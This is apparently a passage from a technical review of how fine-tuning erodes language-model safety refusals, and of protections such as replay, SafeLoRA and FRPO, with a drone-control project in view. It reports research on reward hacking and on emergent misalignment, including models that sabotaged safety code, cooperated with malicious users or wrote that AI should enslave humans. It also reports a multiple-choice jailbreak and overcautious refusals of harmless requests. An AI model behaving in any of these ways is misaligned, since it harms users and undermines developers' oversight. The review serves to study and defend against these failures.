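Both safety scores fell in every case, although the settings were meant to prevent forgetting. After SFT on chemistry, the average fell by only 1.4 points, but the score on disguised requests fell by about a sixth. After SFT on the law exam, the score on disguised requests halved. Training on the model's own answers did not reliably prevent this, since self-distillation did worse than SFT on disguised requests in two of the three tasks. Developers who care about refusals should therefore set a separate limit for them instead of relying on an average.

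### What harmless data do to refusals

Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, studied refusals directly. They taught a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to refuse, using 10,000 examples, half of them harmful requests with refusals and half harmless requests that only sounded dangerous. They then fine-tuned it with LoRA on ordinary data that contained nothing harmful, and measured how often it gave harmful answers to harmful requests. It did so 66.0% of the time after training on school mathematics, 46.4% after programming, and 6.2% after learning to label film reviews as positive or negative. When a tenth of the fine-tuning data was harmful, the figures rose to between 77% and 87%.

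Labelling reviews is the closest of the three tasks to choosing a drone action, but its 6.2% result may make the model look safer than it is. A model trained to output "positive" or "negative" may do the same when someone asks how to make a poison, and a judge could count that as safe.

Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) show the opposite error in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*. They fine-tuned four models on several tasks, including multiple-choice science questions with one-letter answers. Some of the models then answered safety questions with a single letter too. Llama Guard, the judge model that Alssum and colleagues also used, marked many of these letters as harmful. The measured rate of harmful replies rose from 27.0% to 48.7% for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model and from 6.8% to 35.8% for an 8-billion-parameter one. A single letter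 contains no harmful instructions, so much of this apparent loss of safety was a loss of the ability to write a sensible reply.

The size of the real loss varies widely. Llama Guard marked 5.1% of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's replies as harmful before training on the same school mathematics and 6.9% after. Alssum and colleagues found a much larger effect, 66%. One likely reason is that the newer model had its maker's full safety training, while the older one had only the 10,000 examples, but the two studies also used different questions. Even in the newer study, mathematics training made the model look safer on one set of questions and less safe on another.

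Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend checking whether replies are coherent before interpreting a safety score. They also suggest rewriting safety questions in the format of the trained task, which is the only sensible test for a three-action policy. For example, testers could add an operator's note telling a drone to accelerate when another is close ahead, and count how often the policy obeys. The researchers cite a study in which harmful requests got past refusals when rewritten as forced multiple-choice questions. A menu of three actions is also a forced choice, so the system needs a way to decline that is outside the model, such as handing control to a person.

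Most of these experiments used SFT, but training with rewards can also weaken refusals. Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, gave models safety training and then used GRPO to make them more helpful. Replies became longer, and those to harmful requests also became more detailed. Safety scores fell in every model. The reward favoured helpfulness and did not account for refusals, so training did nothing to preserve them. SFT on long reasoning also weakened refusals in Ren and colleagues' models.

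### When narrow training causes broad damage

Forgetting weakens good behaviour, but narrow training can also produce bad behaviour in unrelated areas. In *Training Large Language Models on Narrow Tasks Can Lead to Broad Misalignment* (*Nature*, 2026), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, with answers that contained security flaws and did not mention them. Afterwards, the model gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, and sometimes wrote that AI should enslave humans. About 20% of its replies to a set of selected questions were harmful, as were about half of the replies from a more recent model.

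The same insecure code did not have this effect when the requests said it was for a computer-security class, so the harm came from what the examples implied about the assistant's intentions, not simply from the code.

MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues found a similar spread under reinforcement learning in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). They gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on tasks where cheating earned the reward. As the model learned to cheat, it also began to cooperate with malicious users and sabotage code for safety research. Ordinary safety training on chat prompts restored good behaviour in conversation but not when the model worked as an agent. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting prevented most of the spread, although the model still cheated.

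Neither experiment involved a control policy. A log of an expert who sometimes accelerates at the wrong moment contains no sign of bad intent, so training on it seems unlikely to have the same effect. The risk is greater for an agent that writes code or uses tools, because it has more ways to cheat and do harm. This is another reason to close reward loopholes before training, such as one that lets a model score by naming all three actions.

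### Protections and their measured effects

**A KL penalty** is the most familiar protection for reward-based training, but it made little difference to forgetting in most of Chen and colleagues' experiments. Developers also normally compute it only on the training prompts. In a model that controls a drone, it would penalise a change in how often the model brakes but not a change in how it answers a harmful request.

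Including **safety examples** in the training data can help a model keep its safety behaviour. In *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a Llama 2 model on 20,000 ordinary instructions and scored its replies to harmful requests from 0 (harmless) to 4. Without safety examples, the average score was 2.37. Adding 150 random safety examples, less than 1% of the data, reduced it to 1.48. When the 150 were all refusals, spread evenly over different kinds of harm, it fell to 1.19. Careful selection mattered less with 1,000 examples, where the average was 0.57 for a random set and 0.53 for a selected one.

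Alssum and colleagues compared several ways of protecting a model during fine-tuning. The table shows four results for school mathematics.

| Method | What it tries to keep unchanged | Harmful answers | Mathematics problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | nothing | 66.0% | 24.8% |
| Elastic weight consolidation | the weights that matter most for safety | 44.8% | 23.8% |
| Learning without forgetting | the model's internal state on the new task's prompts | 2.7% | 20.4% |
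| Dark experience replay | the model's logits on 250 stored safety prompts | 0.5% | 22.0% |

Replay nearly eliminated the harmful answers. Models trained with it solved 2.8 percentage points fewer of the 500 test problems than models trained with ordinary SFT, but that difference is only about one standard error. The larger drawback was excessive caution. When a tenth of the data was harmful, models with replay refused 9% to 16% of harmless requests that sounded dangerous, compared with about 1% after ordinary SFT. Models trained with learning without forgetting refused only 1% to 3%, but their rate of harmful answers rose to 56% when a fifth of the data was harmful.

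Replay would be easy to adapt to a three-action policy. Developers could store a few hundred emergencies with the earlier policy's three probabilities for each, and penalise changes to those probabilities in later training. The stored set should also include routine situations, because an overcautious policy would brake for no reason. It should leave out any emergency that the earlier policy handled badly, since replay preserves mistakes too.

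**A lower learning rate** takes no extra computation in itself, but finding the right one takes several training runs. Joshi and colleagues looked for a warning sign that would make these comparisons unnecessary, but neither the training loss nor the size of the change in the weights distinguished the runs with severe forgetting from the others. Developers therefore have to test the model's old abilities directly. The researchers propose a short search that starts with the smallest batch size and a middle learning rate, then tries lower rates if the old abilities have dropped by more than two points and higher rates otherwise. The search tested four settings instead of 21. It found the best setting for two of their three tasks and came within 2.7 points of the best combined score on the third. They did not test LoRA, so their rates would not carry over directly to the drone project.

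LoRA offers a different protection, because its adapters are separate from the frozen weights. A dispatch system could switch the adapter on for traffic prompts and off for conversation, where the original model would answer exactly as before. If one adapted model has to do both jobs, *SafeLoRA* can adjust the adapter after training. It compares the adapter's changes with the difference between versions of the model with and without safety training, and corrects those that diverge too far. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that, for the larger Llama model trained on mathematics, SafeLoRA reduced harmful replies from 6.9% to 3.2% and lowered accuracy by less than one point. But for the larger Qwen model trained on science, the most accurate SafeLoRA version gave more harmful replies than ordinary LoRA, 9.7% compared with 5.7%, and was slightly less accurate.

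**Training for robustness** acts before any fine-tuning takes place. Sabbaghi and colleagues start from the worst that could happen to a model's reward if later training moved it by up to a given KL divergence. Their method, FRPO (Fine-tuning Robust Policy Optimization), replaces the average reward with

$$-\lambda\,\ln \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-r/\lambda}\big],$$

where $r$ is the reward and a smaller $\lambda$ gives low rewards more weight. Suppose that one policy always scores 0.8, while another scores 1 in 90% of cases and 0 in the rest. The second has the higher average, 0.9. With $\lambda=0.2$, however, FRPO values the first at 0.80 and the second at only 0.45. The second policy is fragile because later training could make its failures more common. A shift of only 0.15 nats is enough to raise their share from 10% to 30%.

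After SFT on general instructions or school mathematics, models with FRPO safety training still refused harmful requests more often than models with GRPO safety training. The FRPO models learned the mathematics about as well, so their higher refusal rate was not simply a result of learning less from the new training. The clearest figures come from a model trained first on mathematics and then on programming. After the second stage, its mathematics score had fallen from 73.0% to 42.3% if the first stage used GRPO, but only to 64.5% if it used FRPO. Programming scores were almost equal. The 64.5% was the best result from seven values of $\lambda$, and the two neighbouring values gave 61.0% and 63.1%.

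A drone developer cannot apply FRPO to the safeguards of a model that another company has already trained. But the developer could use it in the first reward-based stage of task training, so that behaviours such as early braking are more likely to persist when the policy is later trained on new routes or aircraft. The reward would have to measure those behaviours, because FRPO protects only what its reward includes.
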